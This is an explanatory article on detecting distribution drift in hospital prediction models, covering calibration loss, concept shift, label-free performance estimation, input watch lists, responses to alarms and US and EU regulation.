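Even when the inputs a model uses change, the model may not be extrapolating. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, studied a model that predicts at triage whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. They developed it on 133,814 presentations to a hospital in Perth, Australia, in 2016 and 2017, then tested it without updates on 455,496 presentations from 2018 to 2023.

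| Input | Change | PSI |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting complaint | Different mix of complaints | Above 0.25 in all but one quarter |
| Time since last emergency visit | More frequent return visits | 0.1–0.25 in 2018 and 2019, mostly above 0.25 after 2020 |
| Triage category | 0.2 categories more urgent on average | Below 0.07 |
| Age | 1.7 years older on average | Below 0.02 |
| Heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation | Slightly more abnormal | Below 0.01 |

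A domain classifier distinguished the two periods with an AUROC of 0.701. This is substantial drift by the usual rules, but none of these figures measures how many patients were outside the support of the training data. People over 85 made up 5% of all visits. If their share was similar in 2016 and 2017, the training data included more than 6,000 of their visits, so a slightly older population would not have made the model extrapolate.

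The drift in presenting complaint is harder to interpret. It was already large in 2018, which could reflect a new list of complaint codes or a new mix of patients. A code absent from the training data would make the model extrapolate, so counting such codes would show directly whether this is happening.

Williams and colleagues entered three years whenever the time since the last visit was missing, which may partly explain why this input drifted. If the hospital's electronic records didn't go back far in 2016, missing values would have become rarer as the records grew, even if patients returned no more often than before.

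The model's performance changed as follows.

| Measure | 2016–2017 | 2018–2023 average |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.860 | 0.875 |
| Brier score | 0.129 | 0.119 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.012 | 0.047 |
| Average daily error in predicted admissions | 0.04 | 7.42 |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted risk and observed frequency across groups of patients with similar predicted risk. It grew from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points, while the model ranked patients better. The Brier score also improved despite the larger gap, because it squares errors and a gap of this size has little effect on it (0.047 squared is only about 0.002).

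The hospital had about 208 emergency visits a day from 2018 to 2023, so an error of 7.42 admissions is about 3.6 percentage points per visit. So in a typical quarter, most of the calibration error was probably in one direction, with predicted risks too high or too low overall.

Although the model's AUROC rose, a version that the researchers retrained every six months did better, reaching 0.893 in the same years.

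The paper attributes the loss of calibration to covariate drift, but its design can't distinguish covariate drift from concept shift. Patients became slightly older and their cases more urgent, which should have raised the admission rate. Instead, the rate fell from 30.7% in the development years to 28.1% in 2022, the year of the model's worst quarter. The changed mix of complaints might explain the fall, but the hospital may also have become less willing or able to admit patients with the same needs.

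### Separating the causes of a loss

When predictions do get worse, patients outside the support may account for only part of the loss. The method of Cai and colleagues divides the change in average error into three parts, using a group S of patients whose inputs are common in both the old and the new data:

new error − old error
= (old error in S − old error overall)
+ (new error in S − old error in S)
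+ (new error overall − new error in S).

Suppose a hospital cancels planned surgery and starts to accept transfers from other hospitals, with these Brier scores:

| Patients | Share before | Share now | Brier score before | Brier score now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned surgery | 50% | 0% | 0.02 | – |
| Emergencies | 50% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Transfers | 0% | 20% | – | 0.30 |

The overall score worsens by 0.096, from 0.060 to 0.156. Only emergencies appear in both periods, so they form the group S. The loss of the easily predicted surgical patients accounts for 0.040 of the rise. A change in how inputs relate to outcome among emergencies accounts for another 0.020, and the transfers account for 0.036. If the transfers' inputs are unlike any in the training data, only that 0.036 is due to extrapolation. An input monitor could detect the missing surgical patients and the new transfers,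 but not the changed risk among emergencies.

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this method to non-clinical data, such as US census records. They examined 169 cases in which a model lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy when it moved to a new setting. In 87% of them, a changed relation between inputs and outcome caused more than half of the loss. An income model that moved from California to Puerto Rico lost 10.3 points, 89% of which came from this cause. Adding people's ability to speak English as an input reduced the loss to 2.1 points. The relation had seemed to change largely because the model lacked an important input, as happens when a hospital model doesn't receive the route of admission.

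This is evidence against assuming that worse predictions come from unfamiliar inputs, but most of these cases involved moving a model from one place to another. In the one natural shift over time that the paper highlights, from 2010 to 2017, performance fell by 6.4 points, and only 13% of that drop came from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. A hospital that monitors its own model over the years may be closer to this case, though one example isn't enough to establish that.

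The same researchers also created a shift in age, with people aged 25 or under making up 80% of the training data but only 20% of the test data. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and the method attributed all of the loss to the inputs. But a fifth of the training data came from older people, so the model had plenty of examples of them. Their incomes were probably harder to predict, since few people under 25 earn more than the $50,000 cut-off. A change in age can therefore make predictions much worse without extrapolation.

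Evidence is mixed on whether models make larger errors on patients unlike any in their training data. In the intensive-care experiments described earlier, models trained without newborns failed on them, but most models trained without planned admissions still did well on those. In imaging, *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) reports that demographic shifts changed the performance of chest X-ray models less, and less predictably, than scanner shifts did. It is reasonable to expect larger errors for such patients, but a hospital needs outcomes from some of them to check.

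### Averages that hide a local failure

A stable overall score doesn't show that the model works for patients outside the support. Suppose that 1% of patients are outside it, and that the model's Brier score is 0.10 for patients inside and 0.30 for those outside. The overall score is

0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.102.

If the share outside rises to 5%, the score becomes

0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.110.

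The number of patients who get poor predictions has grown fivefold, but the average squared error has changed by only 0.008. At the English hospital, which has 1,900 usable admissions a month, the group would grow from 19 patients to 95. If individual squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the monthly average varies by about 0.005 by chance, so staff could easily miss the change.

They would see the problem at once if they scored the 95 patients separately. Even if squared errors in this group had a standard deviation of 0.3, the group's score would have a standard error of about 0.03, so the gap between 0.30 and 0.10 would be more than six standard errors. A score of 0.30 is also worse than the 0.25 they would get by giving every patient a risk of 50%.

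This may be why Kore and colleagues found drift without a fall in average AUROC, while Subasri and colleagues found their largest losses in particular diagnostic groups.

### The veterans' risk score

Predictions can also get worse for reasons that have little to do with the inputs. The Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score of the US Veterans Health Administration estimates the risk that a veteran will die or go into hospital within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) tracked the score from 2016 to 2021, using more than 5 million veterans' records a year. They classed the 10% of veterans with the highest scores as high-risk.

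| | Scores from December 2016 | Scores from December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| Average predicted risk | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Veterans who died or went into hospital | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| High-risk veterans who did so (positive predictive value) | 18.3% | 14.3% |

By the end, the score produced an estimated 18,288 more false positives. The AUROC was stable, but predicted risks in the highest groups no longer matched the outcomes.

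Nineteen inputs shifted noticeably, mostly between 2019 and 2020. They included office visits, telephone consultations, days in hospital and some laboratory results. The researchers name these kinds of input as contributors to the model's decline. But when they retrained the model on the 2016 data without the inputs they had singled out, its performance declined just as much.

The paper's own figures suggest that the positive predictive value fell almost entirely because the outcome rate fell, not because the model ranked veterans less accurately. The model always flags about 10% of veterans, and in 2016 it caught 48% of those who died or went into hospital. If it still caught 48% when the outcome rate was 3.0%, its positive predictive value would be about 14.4%, almost exactly the reported value.

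The model's average prediction was 3.7% in both years, so changes in the veterans' recorded characteristics don't explain that lower rate. The relation between those characteristics and the outcome had changed, which is called concept shift.

The timing supports this. The outcome rate fell from 3.9% for the December 2018 scores to 3.1% for the December 2019 scores, while the average prediction stayed at 3.9%. Staff had recorded the December 2019 inputs before the pandemic reached the United States, so checking those inputs could not have revealed its effects. But the pandemic may not be the whole explanation, because it affected most American hospitals only near the end of that 90-day period.

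### Why input monitoring can't detect pure concept shift

An input monitor calculates its statistic from patients' inputs, or from the predictions the model makes from them. If P(X) stays the same, the statistic has the same distribution whatever happens to P(Y | X). For example, if the risk of death for patients with given readings doubled from 10% to 20%, the monitor would be exactly as likely to raise an alarm as before, and any alarm would be false. A larger sample or a better test wouldn't help, because the inputs contain no information about the change.

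Concept shift often comes with a change in inputs, as it may have with the sepsis alerts of 2020. A monitor can then raise an alarm, but the alarm can't show how much of the change is concept shift. Dolin and colleagues propose testing for label shift first and, if there is none, testing whether the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes has changed. That requires outcomes, or a surrogate that becomes available sooner.

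Knowing the new inputs perfectly isn't enough to calculate a model's accuracy on them. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that the calculation also requires an assumption about the shift that determines the new P(Y | X).

Suppose a model flags every patient with a fever as a possible flu case. In the past, 10% of patients had flu. 80% of patients with flu had a fever, as did 20% of the others, so 26% of all patients had a fever, and 31% of those with a fever had flu. Now 38% of patients have a fever.

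- **Under covariate shift:** the risk for a patient with a fever is unchanged, so 31% of flagged patients have flu.
- **Under label shift:** flu has become more common, and 30% of patients must now have it to produce that many fevers. Then 63% of flagged patients have flu.

The inputs are identical in both cases, yet the model's positive predictive value is twice as high in one as in the other.

### Estimating performance without outcomes

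Several methods estimate a model's current performance before outcomes are known. The simplest assumes that the predicted risks are correct. Suppose a model flags 100 patients with an average predicted risk of 30% and leaves 900 unflagged with an average predicted risk of 5%. This gives 30 expected true positives and 45 expected missed cases, so the method estimates that the model catches 30 of 75 cases, or 40%.

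This works only if the predicted risks are well calibrated for the new patients, which is often in doubt. For the veterans' scores from December 2020, it would have predicted that 3.7% would die or go into hospital, but 3.0% did.

Average thresholded confidence, the method of Garg and colleagues, relies less on calibration. It sets a confidence threshold so that, among past cases with known outcomes, the share above the threshold equals the model's accuracy. If the model was right for 85% of past patients, the threshold is set so that 85% of them are above it. If only 75% of new patients are above that threshold, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

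Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, instead correct the predicted risks for the new mix of patients. Their method has three steps:

1. Use a domain classifier to calculate importance weights for the past patients.
2. Recalibrate the model's predictions on the weighted past patients, whose outcomes are known.
3. Apply the recalibrated risks to the new patients and calculate the expected performance.

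They prove that the error in the estimated accuracy can't exceed the average calibration error that remains after the second step. The method did better than its competitors in more than 900 combinations of census datasets and models. Three of the four researchers work for NannyML, a company that makes monitoring software. The proof also assumes that P(Y | X) stays the same, and Kivimäki (2025) cautions in *Confidence-based monitoring* that the method may not work under concept shift.

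Garg and colleagues' definition of covariate shift also requires every new patient's inputs to be within the support of the old data, so an estimate that relies on it can't show whether extrapolation has made predictions worse. The model's confidence is also a poor guide to errors on unfamiliar inputs, as *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) notes.

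In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) used chest X-rays to test methods that estimate a model's performance without labels. The accuracy estimates were wrong by an average of 0.7 percentage points when the test images came from the same collection as the training images, and by 5 points when they came from a different collection.

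The researchers then added white bars to some images so that, in 80% of the training set, the presence or absence of bars matched that of fluid around the lungs. The model learned to rely on the bars. As more test images broke this pattern, its real performance fell. Its estimated performance fell too, but not far enough, because the model was overconfident about the unusual images. When the researchers varied the share of patients with fluid from 5% to 95%, every method gave poor estimates of at least some measures.

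A fault in the data can also mislead these methods. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, used a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. In one test, customers became less active, and in another, a simulated fault set the recorded activity of half of them to zero. They estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, by reweighting past customers to match the new data. The table compares the average error of that estimate with the error from assuming that nothing had changed.

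| Cause of the drop in recorded activity | Error with reweighting | Error if assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Customers were less active | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| A fault in the data | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Reweighting worked very well when the customers had changed, but was worse than doing nothing when the data were faulty, because it treated active customers whose activity was wrongly recorded as zero as inactive. The same error could occur in a hospital if a program entered zero for every patient whose test results had not arrived. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) introduces a tool of this kind for medical images and presents it as an aid to safe deployment, not a guarantee.

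### From worse predictions to worse care

Whether worse predictions harm patients depends on how staff use them. Suppose a hospital gives extra monitoring to every patient with a predicted risk above 20%. If a patient's true risk is 5% and the model predicts 12%, the patient gets no extra monitoring, just as with a correct prediction. If the true risk is 22% and the model predicts 18%, the error is smaller but the patient misses the extra monitoring. In this hospital, an error of any size affects care only if it puts the patient on the wrong side of the 20% threshold.

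The veterans' study comes closest to measuring an effect on care. The health system tracks the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit. This indicator barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020, but among the high-risk veterans who had a visit, the share who neither died nor went into hospital within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. The indicator had become a poorer guide to whether palliative care was reaching the veterans at greatest risk. These figures don't show that anyone received the wrong care, because a seriously ill person can benefit from palliative care without dying or going into hospital within 90 days.

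In the Australian study, the higher AUROC would have helped a nurse who used the predictions only to decide which patients to discuss first with the admitting team. But a manager who added up the same predictions to plan beds would have been wrong by about seven beds a day.

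## Choosing which variables to watch and responding to an alarm

It is more useful for a hospital to store all 91 inputs of a model like the Toronto one, along with everything its laboratory and admissions office record, but set alarms on only a few variables. If every variable had an alarm, most of the alarms would be false, so staff would soon ignore them.

### What makes a variable worth an alarm

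A variable is worth monitoring only if the model relies on it. A hospital can measure this with permutation importance, which means shuffling the variable's values among past patients and seeing how far the AUROC falls. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, describe how Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children uses the method to find inputs that a model shouldn't have when it makes a prediction. Permutation importance would also help in choosing variables to monitor, but it averages over all patients. If 1% of patients are on dialysis, shuffling the dialysis variable hardly changes the AUROC, even if predictions for those patients depend on it.

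In a logistic model, multiplying a variable's coefficient by a plausible shift gives a more concrete measure of how much the shift would change predictions. With the earlier coefficient of 0.05 per year of age, a two-year increase in age raises the log-odds by 0.1, which turns a predicted risk of 10% into 10.9%. If the coefficient for heart rate is 0.02 per beat per minute, new monitors that read 5 beats too high have the same effect. The increase reflects a real difference in risk for the older patients, but it is an error when the monitors cause it. Variables that instruments can distort should therefore trigger an alarm at a smaller shift.

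The choice also depends on how many training patients and outcome events lie near the ends of a variable's range. Oxford had many young adults, but only 57 events among them. Sex doesn't have this problem if about half the training patients are men.

Some variables affect how others should be interpreted, as age does for heart rate and route of admission does for blood pressure. When one of these variables shifts, the model can give the wrong weight to other inputs, even if those inputs haven't changed.

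The variable should also be likely to change. Staff who buy equipment and plan services often know about changes months ahead, and Yan and colleagues suggest using that knowledge to prepare for them. Finally, someone has to be able to act on the alarm. A warning that fevers have risen in January, for example, is unnecessary because they rise every January.

### Variables the model never receives

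Dolin and colleagues distinguish a model's inputs from other clinical and demographic variables, which the model doesn't use but which can help identify the patients a change affects. A hospital needs a list of each. The second list should include institutional facts such as the referral source, the scanner, and the versions of the laboratory assay and record system.

Federal News Network's *How HHS aims to keep AI-enabled medical devices working as they should* (2024) is an interview with Berkman Sahiner of ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research. It gives the example of a clinic that buys a CT scanner absent from the model's training and test data. Sahiner says clinics typically don't study how the model then performs.

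At Mount Sinai in New York, Noori and colleagues studied a model that predicts whether patients will miss appointments. The model predicted that 31.7% of evening appointments would be missed, but 58.5% were. Department records suggested a reason, since women's health accounted for 42.2% of evening appointments but only 5.9% of the others. Evening appointments made up only 2,122 of 2.9 million predictions, so the error in this group moved the overall average by about 0.02 percentage points, too little for a check on the average to detect.

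Some institutional variables don't need a statistical test. Laboratory staff know the day they change a test kit, and recording it in a shared log alerts others sooner than a chart would. Clalit switched its LDH kit in March 2023, but its monitoring system didn't detect the shift until mid-2023. Statistical tests are for detecting changes that nobody announced, and when one raises an alarm, staff can compare its date with the log.

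### A hospital starts to accept transfers

Suppose the English hospital begins to accept patients transferred from other hospitals, and they replace 190 of its 1,900 monthly admissions. Route of admission isn't one of the model's inputs. The transferred patients have the same spread of ages, heart rates and blood pressures as the other patients.

However, heart rate and blood pressure are related differently in the two groups. In the hospital's usual patients, a fast heart rate tends to go with low blood pressure, and the correlation is −0.5. In the transferred patients, many of whom are on drugs that raise blood pressure or slow the heart, the correlation is +0.5.

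| What the hospital charts | Before | After | Standard error for one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 68 | 68 | 0.5 |
| Mean heart rate | 85 | 85 | 0.3 |
| Mean systolic pressure | 130 | 130 | 0.5 |
| Correlation of heart rate and pressure | −0.50 | −0.40 | 0.02 |
| Admissions by transfer | 0 | 190 | – |

A hospital that charted each input separately would never detect this change. If it charted only the correlation, it would know that something had changed but not what. Charting the admission source would identify the patients at once, but wouldn't show whether their measurements were unusual.

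In practice, transfers would probably also shift some of the averages. Tracking the correlation helps only if the hospital has chosen to monitor that pair of inputs.

### The price of watching everything

A hospital that runs 100 independent tests a week at the 5% level gets about five false alarms a week, or 260 a year. If each takes an hour to investigate, that is about seven weeks of one person's work. If there are also four real shifts a year and the tests detect them all, fewer than 2% of the alarms are real.

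Ten charts that each give one false alarm a year would produce 10 false alarms and 4 real ones annually, provided that they cover the variables that shift. Correcting for multiple tests is an alternative, but it makes each test less sensitive.

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, the researchers used separate charts of AI outputs for each X-ray finding, AI program and direction of change. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and they did not correct for the number of charts. They got four signals and acknowledge that some may be due to chance.

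Real but harmless changes add to the alarms a team has to investigate. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025), a clinical informatics specialist says that predictions always drift when their team checks them, partly because of the season and even the day of the week.

### A watch list for the mortality model

The table applies these criteria to the model that predicts death in hospital.

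| Variable | Statistic | Window | Likely cause | First check | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate and blood pressure feeds | Share missing before imputation | Day | Broken feed or renamed code | Does the bedside monitor show a value? | Repair the feed; pause predictions that depend on it |
| Heart rate at a given temperature | Average gap from the usual line | Day | New thermometers | Device log | Convert the readings |
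| Laboratory values | Median of new results, by test date | Week | New assay or wrong unit | Control samples | Convert the results |
| Lactate testing | Age of the latest result; which patients get a test | Month | New testing policy, or the model's own alerts | Ask the ward | Retrain on recent data |
| Age | Patients in age bands with few training deaths | Month | New nursing home or service | Route and ward of the extra patients | Flag predictions; collect outcomes |
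| Admission source | Admissions by each route; any new category | Week | Transfers or cancelled surgery | Ask the admissions office | Compare deaths with predictions by route |
| All inputs together | Patients beyond the distance cut-off | Month | New kind of patient | Read the patients' records | Withhold predictions for them |
| Assay, device and software versions | None; a dated log entry | Before the change | Planned upgrade | Test old and new side by side | Approve or delay the switch |

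Technical faults usually affect many patients at once, so a day's data is enough to detect them. Rare kinds of patients take longer to detect because their cases accumulate slowly.

The list includes the age of the latest lactate result because the risk predicted by BEACON, the Bern model, fell as laboratory results got older. In patients whose circulation was about to fail, the predicted risk dropped from 0.18 to 0.01. An earlier test of the model found only a minor effect, but it excluded the times when lactate or blood pressure was missing, which is when old results do the most harm.

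The Hospital for Sick Children has a broader system that compares the past month's inputs and predictions with the development data every night. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the mean distance of two distributions from their average. Unlike the PSI, this divergence stays finite when a new category appears. If transfers rise from none to 10% of admissions, the divergence is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

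A one-month window is too slow to catch a broken feed, because if a feed fails today, the missing values make up only about a thirtieth of the data checked tonight. The hospital's program also tracks the share of values that are missing or out of range, and the standard deviation of each input.

### What to do after an alarm

Dolin and colleagues propose a sequence of tests. A hospital first tests for a shift, then tests whether performance has fallen by more than an agreed margin. If it has, the hospital identifies the affected patients, collects labels for them and recalibrates the model. For the mortality model, it makes sense to add a search for data faults at the start and to identify the affected patients before testing performance. The performance test needs outcomes, which may be expensive to collect for every patient.

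Before recalibrating a model in response to an alarm, staff should **rule out a data fault**. A computer scientist told Owens and colleagues about a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher happened to notice. Anyone who recalibrated a model during that time would have fitted it to the wrong results. In the transfers example, staff would check whether the admissions office had renamed a category.

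This step requires a record of the inputs the model received. The FAMOS platform kept raw monitoring data for 30 days, and the researchers extracted the second site's data too late, so they couldn't analyse that site's inputs or AI outputs. Noori and colleagues propose a standard log called MedLog, with an entry for every prediction that includes the model version, inputs, output and, where possible, the outcome. Such logs grow quickly. The Bern pilot produced 223,840 entries for 212 patients, more than 1,000 per patient. Hospitals can save space by keeping detailed entries for a short time and summaries for longer.

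To find the patients responsible for a shift, staff can leave out a suspected group and recalculate the statistic. Without the transferred patients, the correlation between heart rate and blood pressure returns to −0.50, so those patients account for the whole shift.

The hospital can check whether the transferred patients' combinations of heart rate and blood pressure are covered by the training data by using the Mahalanobis distance, with a cut-off at the 99.9th percentile of the training data. About 6 of the 190 transferred patients exceed this cut-off each month, compared with an expected 0.2 among 190 ordinary patients. The model is probably extrapolating for those six. The other 184 have ordinary combinations of the two vital signs, but their predictions could still be wrong because the model's inputs don't include their earlier treatment.

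**Obtaining outcomes for those patients** can reveal an excess of deaths that is hard to detect in hospital-wide totals. For example, a model might predict an average risk of 5.7% for transferred patients when 9% die. After three months, 51 of 570 transferred patients would have died, compared with 32 expected, an excess of more than three standard deviations. Across the whole hospital, there would be 344 deaths, compared with 325 expected, an excess of only about one standard deviation.

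The hospital could withhold predictions for the six patients beyond the cut-off, since it has little evidence about people like them. For the others, the right response depends on how well the model ranks them by risk. If it ranks them well but its predicted risks are too low, recalibration is enough. Adding about 0.5 to each transferred patient's log-odds would raise the average risk from 5.7% to roughly 9%. If the ranking is poor, the model needs retraining, but 51 deaths are very few for a model with 91 inputs, so the hospital would have to wait for more data or get data from elsewhere. In Toronto, retraining after an alarm worked better than retraining on a schedule.

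Pausing the model is the right response when a fault corrupts many predictions and staff can't tell which ones. It is also a reasonable precaution when alerts overwhelm the people who have to answer them, as happened at Michigan in 2020.

Restricting a model can also block correct warnings. Doctors in Bern complained about frequent BEACON alarms just after admission, and 16.5% of all alarms in the logs came in the first hour. The alarm rate in that hour was about the same for patients who later deteriorated and those who didn't. The hospital stopped sending that hour's alarms, including the correct ones, to doctors, who are usually at the bedside then anyway.

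Evaluating a model after it has changed care can be misleading. Yan and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether a test will be ordered and whose predictions automatically trigger that order, so every alert would seem correct. They also run new models on live data before showing anyone the predictions, and a hospital could do the same with a retrained model.

### Who does the work

Owens and colleagues interviewed 21 experts, mostly in the United States, and found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan, even at large academic centres, although nearly all the experts knew that models can deteriorate. One chief medical informatics officer recalled that nobody was monitoring anything about five years earlier, so checking once a year had been an improvement.

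The interviews also suggest why no one takes on the job. A machine-learning researcher doubted that researchers should do it. Several people thought hospital IT departments were too busy keeping existing systems running. A legal expert objected to leaving the doctor as the only safeguard against errors. Staff who learn to maintain a model may also leave for better-paid work.

One interviewee suggested copying American hospital laboratories, which must appoint a director responsible for checking tests locally, even those the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved. This seems the most practical idea in the study. The director can delegate the work, but everyone knows whom to call. Likewise, each row of the watch list would need a named person who receives the alarm and someone with the authority to pause the model.

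The study is small and can't show how common the problem is. Some hospitals have organized monitoring, including the Mayo Clinic and the Hospital for Sick Children, but they are large institutions with specialist staff. ECRI (2026), an American patient-safety organization, surveyed 124 people, mostly managers of quality, safety and risk. In the previous year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure whether they had. The survey covered many kinds of AI, including programs that write clinical notes, so it provides little information about prediction models.

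Hospitals without such staff could buy monitoring as a service. FAMOS runs on a platform from the company Newton's Tree, some of whose staff took part in the study. Two British hospital trusts each processed their own X-rays, and only summaries without patient identities left the site. Results reached a dashboard on average 20 seconds after an image arrived. The researchers suggest that one service for several AI vendors could cost less than separate systems. They showed that the software runs in a simulation with old X-rays, but not whether it would benefit patients. They leave staffing, costs and the response to alarms to future work.

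### What US and EU rules require

The US FDA regulates prediction models that count as medical devices, which excludes many of the models hospitals use. Its draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, contains only nonbinding recommendations and is marked "Not for Implementation". Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027. However, an FDA agenda puts the final version of this draft on its B-list, for guidance the agency will publish if resources allow.

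FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a device in advance, including retraining. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each one, though some modifications still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). A hospital that buys such a model can restrict it or stop using it after an alarm, but will usually depend on the manufacturer to retrain it.

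Neither of these documents requires a hospital to monitor a model's inputs. The FDA is starting to collect evidence through a contract that ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from AI devices in US hospitals and publish the results in an online tool. The FDA has authorized more than 1,600 AI devices. ECRI is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so the results will not be available soon.

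Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) sets a clearer duty to monitor products once they are on the market. The provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Hospitals may supply some of these data, but this article puts the duty on the provider. It doesn't prescribe any test of the inputs.

This duty doesn't apply yet to AI in medical devices. EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, lists the Act as in force and amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

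Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that providers no longer have to follow a European Commission template for their monitoring plans. The amendment also lets the Commission limit particular duties under the Act where product law already gives equivalent protection. The original Act (European Union, 2024) already let providers include AI monitoring in the plans that product law requires. A manufacturer could therefore meet its duties with a plan based on outcomes and complaints, and a hospital that wants to know when its own patients, scanners or test kits have changed would still have to check for itself.
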